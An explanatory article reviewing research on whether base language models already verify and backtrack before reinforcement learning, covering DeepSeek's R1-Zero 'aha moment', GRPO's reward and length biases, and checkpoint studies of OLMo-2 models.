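# Evidence that base language models already contain the reasoning behaviors of thinking models

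## Base models, reasoning training and the "aha moment"

A base model is a large language model that has been trained only to predict text, and not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it can continue the document by drawing one token after another. A thinking model is a base model that has been trained further, so that it writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI released the first thinking model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, along with an account of how it was trained.

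Thinking models do much better than base models at competition mathematics and programming. Their text also differs from a base model's, because they check their work, abandon approaches that fail and try again. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about where these behaviors come from. The further training may have taught them, or the base model may have already learned them from the many examples of human (and lately machine) problem-solving in its pretraining data, in which case the further training only put them to use.

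A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Suppose a model working on x² − 3x = 10 arrives at x = 4. If it substitutes 4 back into the equation, gets 16 − 12 = 4 and notes that this is not 10, it has carried out a verification, which is a check of a result against the problem. If it then stops guessing values and factors the equation instead, it has backtracked, meaning that it dropped a failed approach and tried another. Self-reflection is the wider term for text in which a model re-examines its earlier steps, including verification and backtracking. A reflection marker is a word such as "wait" or "hmm" that often opens such a passage. A model can also write "wait" without checking anything, so counting these words does not reliably measure self-reflection.

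### From base model to thinking model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller, more selective mix that often contains mathematics, code and synthetic reasoning traces. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models whose developers released the data from each stage, and it describes the mid-training mix as high-quality data "designed to jump-start reasoning". A model that has gone through mid-training is still called a base model, even though it may have been trained on many examples of a machine stopping to check itself. What base models contain can therefore differ between early 2024 and 2026.

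From there, a developer can use distillation, reinforcement learning, or both. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning traces written by another, usually stronger, model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes fine-tuning several open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning traces, with no further training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples its own solutions to problems with known answers, an automatic check identifies the correct ones, and training makes those more probable. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, using AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The model solved 47.0% of the problems after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after distillation from R1.

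DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's base model on a few thousand worked examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the larger collection, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. For the first stage, human annotators rewrote reasoning traces in a conversational style, which a language model then copied at scale. DeepSeek warns that its own engineering is mainly responsible for R1's vivid reasoning patterns. R1 is therefore poor evidence of where reflection comes from, since a model trained to imitate reflective text will produce it. A model that improved without any such examples in its fine-tuning is more informative.

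### What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. Researchers now call this procedure zero-RL. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to using the tags, with no separate reward for reflection.

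Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several sampled answers. The answers grew longer throughout training. DeepSeek measured how reflective they were by counting occurrences of ten words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and this count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly occurred early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

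DeepSeek illustrated the change with a passage from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation, x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Soon after, it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and starts again, step by step. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for both the model and the researchers, and used the same phrase for the sudden increase in the model's use of "wait". *Nature* published the account in September 2025 as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Both versions present the episode as self-evolution, in which the model, given the right incentives, developed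 problem-solving strategies that nobody had explicitly taught it.

The passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The fourth-degree equation is correct and factors into (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0, so the approach the model interrupted was workable. The model then squares both sides of the same equation again, and the printed excerpt ends before any new method or answer appears. DeepSeek omitted some lines before the "wait", and they may contain a mistake that justified it. But the excerpt as printed shows self-reflection in an unusually human tone, without a caught error or a successful change of approach.

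The word counts have problems too. The list of ten includes "but" and "however", which occur in any extended argument. Longer answers also have room for more of every word, and DeepSeek does not explain whether it adjusted for length. The spike in "wait" falls close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both accuracy and answer length to that change. The higher limit may also have led the model to write "wait" more often, without any sudden insight.

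According to an appendix, DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, with no deliberately synthetic data, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The appendix adds that the model had been exposed to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which equipped it to produce plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This account is close to the position of DeepSeek's critics, as is the conclusion of Guo and colleagues that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning and that training unlocks it. The critics' most direct point is that DeepSeek-V3-Base writes reflective passages before any reinforcement learning, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

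DeepSeek anticipated the objection about contaminated data. It ran about 10,000 updates of zero-RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1 and so before o1's output could spread across the web. The trained model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model. This is good evidence that zero-RL can raise accuracy without leaked traces from thinking models. It doesn't show whether zero-RL produces reflection, because DeepSeek reports only this model's accuracy, and people were writing "wait, that's wrong" on the web long before 2024. The choice of base model also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on AIME, and the models began repeating themselves as their answers got longer.

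### How reward strengthens a behavior

The algorithm behind R1-Zero makes it clearer what reinforcement learning can and cannot do with a base model. It is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the rest:

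advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes the tokens in an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Other terms limit how far the model can move in one step and how far it can drift from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose a model generates a group of eight answers, and each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. If only one is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38. A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare, since each correct answer would get an advantage of only +1 if four of the eight were correct.

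If none of the eight answers is correct, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question at that step. The same is true when all eight are correct. Some later versions of the method, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discard both kinds of group. R1-Zero also rewards the use of tags, so wrong answers could still earn different rewards if their formats differed, but the model would learn only about format from them. Liu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning cannot improve a base model that is unable to sample a solution with the right final answer to any question, because there is no reward signal. A model that fails on one question can still improve on others and then be better able to solve the hard one.

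Likewise, GRPO cannot reward backtracking that the model never samples. If 1% of a base model's answers contain backtracking, a group of 16 answers, the size DeepSeek used, has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of including at least one that backtracks. Each training step of R1-Zero covered 32 questions and so 512 answers, of which about five would backtrack. Over the whole run, the model wrote more than five million answers. Even a behavior that started at one in a million answers would appear about five times if its rate never changed, though five occurrences would leave very little for GRPO to reinforce.

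Whether the behavior becomes more common depends on whether it is associated with success. If ordinary attempts solve a question 10% of the time and attempts with backtracking solve it 30% of the time, the backtracking attempts in a large group would have an average advantage of about +0.65, while the ordinary ones would average just below zero. Each version of the model then backtracks a little more often than the last, so a behavior that is barely noticeable in the base model can become conspicuous after thousands of steps. Someone who looks only at the finished model would find it hard to tell whether training amplified the behavior or created it.

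Two features of the algorithm complicate this picture. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a pointless "wait" in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and such words can become more common without helping. Length can also grow for reasons unrelated to reflection. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyze, the update divides each answer's contribution by its length, so the penalty on each token of a wrong answer with 1,000 tokens is a tenth of what it would be with 100. Training may therefore make wrong answers longer. DeepSeek's report on R1 prints the objective without this division, so it is unclear how much the bias affected R1-Zero. The bias is still a reason not to treat longer answers as a sign of deeper reasoning.

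### Four senses of "already contains"

The claim that a base model already contains reflection can mean at least four different things, and the evidence for each looks different.

In the plainest sense, a base model contains a reasoning behavior if it sometimes writes it. A researcher can test this by sampling many answers and looking for checks and changes of approach. This sense matters most directly for reinforcement learning, because reward acts on what the model samples. The result depends on the prompt, the number of samples, and who or what judges whether a passage is really a check.

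A base model may also represent something related to the behavior internally, whether or not the behavior appears in its output. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and a direction in the space of those numbers can correspond to a recognizable property of the text. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites work by Ward and colleagues suggesting that base models already have latent directions for backtracking. This should not be very surprising, since detecting an arithmetic slip in a forum post helps a model predict the next line. But a model can detect such slips and still never correct one in its own solutions.

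The third sense is that an intervention can induce the behavior. Researchers usually do this with a steering vector, a direction they add to the model's activations as it generates text to make a behavior more or less likely. If a base model starts checking its work under steering, much of the machinery for checking was presumably already there. How much is debatable, because the vector itself could supply part of the skill. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, for example, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) fit their vectors so that the base model reproduces a thinking model's next token. A behavior that appears only under steering might also be one that the base model would not produce in a million ordinary samples.

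Finally, the base model may reach the same answers if it gets enough tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. According to the survey, Yue and colleagues found that thinking models do better at pass@1 but that their base models catch up when k is large. This result doesn't show how the base models reach their answers. A model that solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts has a pass@256 of about 92%, even if it never reconsiders a step and someone else has to pick out the correct answer.

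Finding a backtracking direction does not show that the base model backtracks, and finding matching pass@k curves does not show that it reflects at all. Conversely, reflective phrases do not show that a base model reflects well, because it can write "let me check" in a tenth of its answers and check badly every time.

### When and how

There are three main interpretations of what reasoning training does. The first is that it creates behaviors the base model was incapable of, such as verifying and backtracking. R1-Zero's "aha moment" was initially presented as an example of this. The second is that training makes existing behaviors more frequent. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask whether reinforcement learning introduces the word "wait" in models that lack it or makes it more frequent in models that inherited it from their data. The third is that training teaches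 the model when to use behaviors it already has.

How often a model verifies its steps is easy to confuse with when it does so. Suppose two models each verify one step in ten, but one picks the steps at random and the other mostly picks steps that contain a mistake. The second will catch far more errors, even though both verify equally often. Training could improve the timing without making verification more frequent. It could also make the model verify more often without choosing the steps any better, which would lengthen the answers with little gain in accuracy.

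Venhoff and colleagues draw the sharpest distinction between knowing how to reason and knowing when. They define a reasoning mechanism as a single operation, such as verifying an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, and contrast it with a heuristic that determines where in a trace each mechanism is used. In these terms, knowing how to verify means substituting the value, doing the arithmetic and drawing the right conclusion once a check has begun, while knowing when means starting a check where one is worth making. A rough test is to stop a base model just after an error and supply the opening words of a check. If it goes on to find the error, it could verify but had failed to start. If it writes "wait", repeats the faulty line and carries on, failing to start a check was not its only problem.

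The distinction between knowing how to reason and knowing when is less clear than it sounds. Good timing often requires the model to notice that something has gone wrong, and noticing errors is a large part of verification. If a thinking model supplies the timing in an experiment, it may also be supplying error detection, which would be a larger contribution than "only when" suggests.

The answer may also depend on the training method. Distillation gives a model complete demonstrations, including kinds of checks it may never have written, so it can teach the model how to check. Reinforcement learning can only select from the model's own samples, which makes the second and third readings a natural fit. But the effects of selection add up over training. If a base model's checks find the error one time in five, and reward favors the answers in which they do, thousands of updates could produce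 a model whose checks nearly always work. Whether that counts as a new skill or better use of an old one depends partly on how well the base model could check its answers before training.

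## Reflection counted in base models' outputs

If zero-RL created reflection, base models should not reflect before that training. The easiest way to check is to sample many of their answers and look for reflection. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore did this within three weeks of R1's release, after several groups had reported "aha moments" in small replications of R1-Zero.

### The pilot study of February 2025

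Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, gave 500 questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, to base models from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Microsoft's Rho-Math and Llama 3. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, so they wrapped each question in a prompt template. They tried DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero and a chat format from another replication, and used whichever one each model followed better. They then sampled eight answers per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 answers per model. At higher temperatures, a model more often picks a token other than the most probable one.

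The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck", "rethink", "try again" and "let's think again", which people had verified as signs of self-reflection. They left out "wait" because it can appear in rambling text with no self-reflection. Different models used different phrases, which the researchers attributed to pretraining data.

Liu and colleagues' main finding was that the aha moment appears "at epoch 0", meaning before any reinforcement learning. They saw self-reflection in every model family except Llama 3. It was more frequent at higher temperatures, and the Qwen2.5 models produced the most. Most of the open replications had started from Qwen2.5, so the researchers behind them may have credited training with something the model already did. One replication had showcased a question on which its trained model corrected itself. Liu and colleagues gave the same question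 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any reinforcement learning, and it also corrected itself.

However, the reflections were often unhelpful. Some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reflections double-checked a correct result or repaired a wrong one, but others made the answer worse. In one case, the model had correctly found x = 12, then reconsidered and introduced x = 4. In another, it kept re-examining its work and never reached a valid answer. Liu and colleagues call both kinds of failure "superficial self-reflection".

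To see how common the problem was, they counted reflection phrases in correct and incorrect answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most were in incorrect answers, and they concluded that base models are prone to superficial reflection. The count doesn't establish that. The group's next paper reports that, with the same template, this model solves only 33.0% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 test problems. If about two-thirds of its answers are wrong, most reflection phrases will appear in wrong answers even if reflecting makes no difference. Hard questions probably also prompt more reflection, and an answer stuck in a loop can repeat the same phrase many times. Individual cases, such as the one with x = 12, are better evidence of bad checking than the totals.

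In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. An answer earned 0 if a program could not parse it, 0.1 if it was well formatted but wrong, and 1 if it was correct. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish in time and use the right format, and its answers got shorter as long failures disappeared. Then it began to make more attempts per puzzle, and its answers got longer again. Liu and colleagues describe this process as turning "originally superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection".

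The pilot study is an early source for the view that base models already reflect. But it also claims that training improves how well a model reflects, as well as how often, so it doesn't support the stronger view that training only teaches a model when to reflect. Its evidence for better reflection is thin, because reward and response length would both rise if the model made more attempts of the same quality.

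### The base model under R1-Zero

The pilot study left out DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. The same group tested it in March 2025 in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template and compared it with three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B.

Liu and colleagues first checked how far each of the six models behaved like a plain text predictor. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models answered every question, while DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the six to answer. Qwen2.5-Math's developers had included question-and-answer data from chat models in its pretraining, so its reflection could come from that data. Liu and colleagues thought DeepSeek-V3-Base looked like a nearly pure base model, which makes it the more interesting test.

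This time they used a stricter method. They cut the list to fifteen phrases, including "recheck", "re-evaluate" and "double-check", and dropped "wait" and "try again" because both had produced many false positives. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer contained self-reflection. Each method caught some of the other's mistakes. The phrase search wrongly flagged an answer that proposed to increase a number k "and check again", which is only a step in a search. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged one that tried 496, saw that it was not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492.

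DeepSeek-V3-Base still produced what Liu and colleagues call "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it begins a calculation, writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In a word problem about dog walkers, it rejects a solution and suggests looking for an error. Neither passage, as printed, contains any of the fifteen phrases, so the phrase search would miss two of the best examples in the paper. In a third example the model writes "Aha!", but to introduce a new idea, not to re-examine an old one. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the pilot study had found nothing, "think again" now turned up frequently, so the results depend heavily on the choice of phrases.

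The measured rate of reflection also depends on whether a study counts questions or answers. Liu and colleagues marked a question as showing self-reflection if at least one of its eight answers did. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model reflected spontaneously in about 0.6% of its answers to MATH500. At that rate, if answers were independent, about 4.7% of questions (1 − 0.994⁸) would have at least one reflective answer in eight, which is almost eight times the rate per answer.

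Reflection in 0.6% of answers is too rare to contribute much to the model's accuracy, and someone who asks a single question will almost never see it. But at this rate, about three of the 512 answers in each step of R1-Zero's training would contain reflection, which is enough for RL to reinforce. The count is therefore evidence against the idea that zero-RL had to create reflection from scratch. It doesn't show whether the base model's checks were any good.

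In an appendix to the March paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether the answers of R1-Zero itself are more accurate when they contain reflection. They picked the questions on which R1-Zero reflected in at least one of eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection, question by question. For nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

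Reflection could still be useful despite this result. If R1-Zero solves an easy question every time, its reflective and non-reflective answers are equally accurate, so the question falls in the "no more accurate" half. A model may also reflect mainly on attempts that are going badly, as people do. Reflective answers would then start at a disadvantage, and equal accuracy could mean that reflection had corrected some of them. Liu and colleagues note that reflection might help the model explore during training even if it brings no benefit afterwards.

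### Accuracy that a prompt takes away

Liu and colleagues showed that a base model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. This matters because reports of zero-RL usually give accuracy before and after training, and readers tend to credit the difference to new reasoning ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5% with the Qwen chat template, 23.8% with four worked examples before the question (a traditional way to test base models), and 0.0% with R1-Zero's template.

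The same weights produced all four figures. But someone who starts zero-RL with the R1 template will see accuracy climb from zero, partly because the model is learning to handle an unfamiliar prompt. The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the Qwen template, and it reached an average of 51.4%. That is 24.9 points above the base model with the same template but only 13.2 points above the base model with no template, so nearly half of the apparent gain could be the model recovering accuracy it had lost because of the template.

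They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with three prompt setups. Before training, it averaged 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with no template. After training on a suitable set of questions, all three reached about 40%. With the R1 template, the model levelled off at a lower score when it was trained on a narrow set of questions. With the Qwen template, the best result came from training on grade-school problems much easier than the test, which suggests that training reinforced abilities the model already had.

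The problem persists. Kou and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH500 rose from 10.8% for the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to 91.4% for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a zero-RL model trained from it. They note that the base model scores badly with the template they used. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 68.6% for the same base model on the same benchmark, using a different prompt and always taking the most probable token.

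### Longer answers without more reflection

The pilot study already gave a reason to doubt the other sign that people read as emerging reflection, which was that answers grew longer during training. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH problems, answers shortened for about 1,700 updates and then lengthened, but the number of reflection phrases did not rise and fall with answer length.

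In the March paper they traced part of the growth to GRPO's division by answer length. Suppose the model samples four answers to a question, two correct and two wrong, so that the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Push on each token, with division | Push on each token, without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 | +1 |
| Correct, long | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 | +1 |
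| Wrong, short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 | −1 |
| Wrong, long | 1,600 | −1 | −0.000625 | −1 |

With division, the update pushes down each token of the short wrong answer eight times as hard as each token of the long one. Among correct answers, it favors the short one over the long one by a factor of four. On questions that the model mostly gets wrong, the first effect should outweigh the second.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with a version they call Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Answers got longer in both runs while reward was rising. Once the improvement slowed, they kept getting longer with GRPO but largely stopped with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. So the bias explains some but not all of the growth in these runs.

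The bias may have contributed little to the length of R1-Zero's answers. On Liu and colleagues' MATH questions, correct answers averaged 621 characters for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both grew about eightfold. If the bias had driven the growth, incorrect answers should have grown more than correct ones. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero gets different questions wrong, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's report, which prints the objective without the division.

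Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, saw the opposite when they applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model. They first left out the division to encourage longer answers, and got answers full of redundant steps. They later restored it to control length. The two stages also differed in other ways, including the starting model, so this doesn't refute the result from Dr. GRPO, but it does confirm that length depends on details of the algorithm unrelated to reflection.

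### Ten base models

Zeng and colleagues accepted that Qwen2.5 models reflect before reinforcement learning, and argued that this makes them unrepresentative of base models in general. They applied zero-RL to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, rewarding only correct answers to about 8,000 math problems. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by each answer's length, so the bias that division introduces can't explain their results.

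They had GPT-4o label four behaviors in answers to OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems. The behaviors were verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking a problem into smaller steps) and enumeration (working through the possible cases). The accuracy figures below are averages over six benchmarks.

| Base model | Change in behaviors during zero-RL | Accuracy before and after |
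|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Subgoal setting up four- to fivefold; some growth in verification and enumeration | 12.1% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | As for Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Frequent from the start, little change | 40.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Frequent from the start, little change | 45.9% → 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold | 10.6% → 22.0% |
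| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Verification and enumeration up three- to fourfold | 11.3% → 29.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking up from almost 0% to about 50% | 27.6% → 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Rare throughout | 5.3% → 18.6% |

Answers got longer in nine of the ten models, for different reasons. In Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, length rose together with verification and enumeration. In Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, length rose but these behaviors barely changed. Mistral-7B's long answers were incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle about 4,000 tokens at a time, did not give longer answers, yet its accuracy rose 22 points. Qwen2.5-32B gained 16 points while checking its work about as often as before, so accuracy can evidently improve a lot without more reflection.

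Mistral-Small-24B is the strongest evidence against the claim that base models already reflect. Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging "from scratch". But a behavior that appears in "almost 0%" of answers could still occur often enough for reward to reinforce it. Each of their training steps covered 8,192 answers, so a behavior that occurred in one answer in a thousand would appear about eight times per step.

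The prompt may also have suppressed reflection in the base models. Zeng and colleagues used a chat format for both Mistral-Small-24B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. One of the answers they print from the untrained Mistral model consists of the words "Step-by-step solution:" and a fragment of a chat marker, so the model had no work to check. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, Liu and colleagues had found that R1-Zero's template worked better than this chat format, and the base model did write "let's try again" with that template. Some of the growth that Zeng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the models learning to handle the chat format. This probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because the untrained Mistral-Small-24B still solved 43.6% of MATH500 with that format.

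Researchers also disagreed about how to count reflection. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, seven reflection keywords stayed rare throughout training, while the amount of reflection labeled by GPT-4o rose steadily. Zeng and colleagues read the answers and concluded that keyword counts miss a lot of checking. This is surely true of Mistral-Small-24B. Kou and colleagues found "wait" only seven times in 1.5 million tokens from the trained model, so anyone counting that word would have missed the whole change. In one answer, the model tries b = 0, works out the corresponding value of a, substitutes both into a second equation and finds that they don't satisfy it. It then writes "Let's try another possibility" and reaches the correct solution.

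Language-model judges also make mistakes. In a small blind audit by Kou and colleagues, one judge put a base model's rate of revisions at 26.0%, while human experts agreed on 1.3%. A second judge came close to the experts. GPT-4o may also have overcounted verification in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-Math-7B computes a dot product and two magnitudes to find an angle. Zeng and colleagues say that the model recalculates them, but in the printed answer it computes each one for the first time.

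Another answer from the trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, which the paper presents as backtracking, contains a real check that goes wrong. The problem involves three consecutive multiples of 3 with average a and four consecutive multiples of 4, and the smallest and largest of the seven numbers must average 42. The model correctly derives a = 27. It then lists the multiples of 4 incorrectly, tests its numbers against the condition and gets 23 instead of 42. It responds to the mismatch with "Let's try again", but it only averages a different pair, gets 27, states that this equals a and stops. The final answer is right, so GRPO would reinforce every token, including the failed check.

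## The stage of training at which reflection appears

Sampling a finished base model can show that it reflects before reinforcement learning, but not when it learned to do so. Researchers need checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training, to determine the timing. Few developers release them, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes many for its OLMo models, so much of the evidence about timing comes from that family.

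### Errors planted in OLMo-2's reasoning

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints had been trained on between 38 billion and 6 trillion tokens, and all came from the first stage of pretraining, before any mid-training.

Base models reflect rarely, and each makes different mistakes, so spontaneous reflection is hard to compare across checkpoints. The team therefore gave every checkpoint the same planted mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they had DeepSeek-V3 convert a correct solution into a short program, introduce an error and turn the program back into prose. They used seven kinds of error, such as altering the last calculation or leaving out a necessary step. After discarding versions that still reached the right answer,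 they had 9,070 flawed solutions to 1,319 problems. Each checkpoint received the problem, the flawed solution and the word "Wait,", and continued from there. The team built similar tests from a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, two code-reasoning tasks, a set of logic and language puzzles, and trivia questions.

In one problem, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The flawed solution correctly calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but gives the total as $80. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 353 billion tokens continued, "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" It then added the mechanic's fee and gave the correct total, $230.

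In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, the model recovered from at least one planted error. This test is easy to pass, because one correct answer among thousands was often enough and the team credited every correct answer to reflection, even if the text never mentioned a mistake. The trend over pretraining is more informative. To measure it, the team used DeepSeek-V3 to identify answers that explicitly acknowledged an error. Compared with human labels, it raised few false alarms but missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the cases. On GSM8K, the rate of explicit reflection correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The rate of correct answers with explicit reflection also rose with compute (a correlation of 0.86), while the rate of correct answers without it did not (0.01).

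The checkpoints did worse with their own mistakes. Shah and colleagues kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, and gave each checkpoint its own failed attempt followed by "Wait,". At least one correction occurred in 154 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset. Checkpoints with more pretraining acknowledged errors more often on all six datasets, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88. Accuracy correlated less with pretraining, at 0.26 on GSM8K and 0.09 on the trivia questions. The models apparently learned to acknowledge errors before they learned to correct them. The choice of questions must have contributed to this gap, since even the most trained checkpoint had failed all of them on its first attempt.

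The supplied "Wait," did much of the work. On the cleaned-up GSM8K, the team compared it with no added words and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with plain "Wait," fell between the other two and followed a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × A + (1 − e) × B

Here e is the share of answers in which the model explicitly reflects, and A is its accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake. B is the share of problems it gets right without explicit reflection when the prompt adds nothing. So when a checkpoint treated "Wait," as the start of a correction, it was as accurate as when the prompt admitted the mistake, and pretraining made this happen more often.

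Partly trained OLMo-2 models therefore had some ability to verify solutions, since they could often finish a check that someone else had started. They were less likely to depart from a flawed solution unprompted. In a separate measurement, the checkpoints assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer that followed from the flawed solution than to the right answer. This gap shrank during pretraining and nearly closed in some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints.

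However, every solution in these tests led to a wrong answer, so a model that responded to each "Wait," with "that is not the answer" would get a perfect score for explicit reflection without detecting anything. A habit of disagreeing is not enough to find the missing $150, so the successful repairs are better evidence than the rate of acknowledgment. A test that separates detection from habit also needs error-free solutions, which Kou and colleagues later included in a test of other models.

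### Where the word "wait" comes from

OLMo-2 models can make use of "Wait,", but they rarely write it. The finished 7-billion-parameter base model uses the word 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the instruction-following models trained from it never use it. Kou and colleagues made these counts in an October 2026 survey of 120 released or final models answering MATH500 problems. They counted every spelling of the word and treated rates below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens as near absence. The table gives some of their results.

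| Model | Training step | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after | MATH500 accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL from Qwen2.5-32B | 0 → below 0.01 | 10.8% → 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation into Qwen2.5-32B | below 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8% → 89.5% |
| General-Reasoner-4B | Zero-RL from Qwen3-4B | below 0.01 → 0.29 | 71.2% → 79.0% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1% → 35.7% |
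| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL from the finished base | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL from MiMo-7B | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8% → 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seeded with "Wait," | GRPO after light fine-tuning | 7.52 → 0 | 41.0% → 77.6% |

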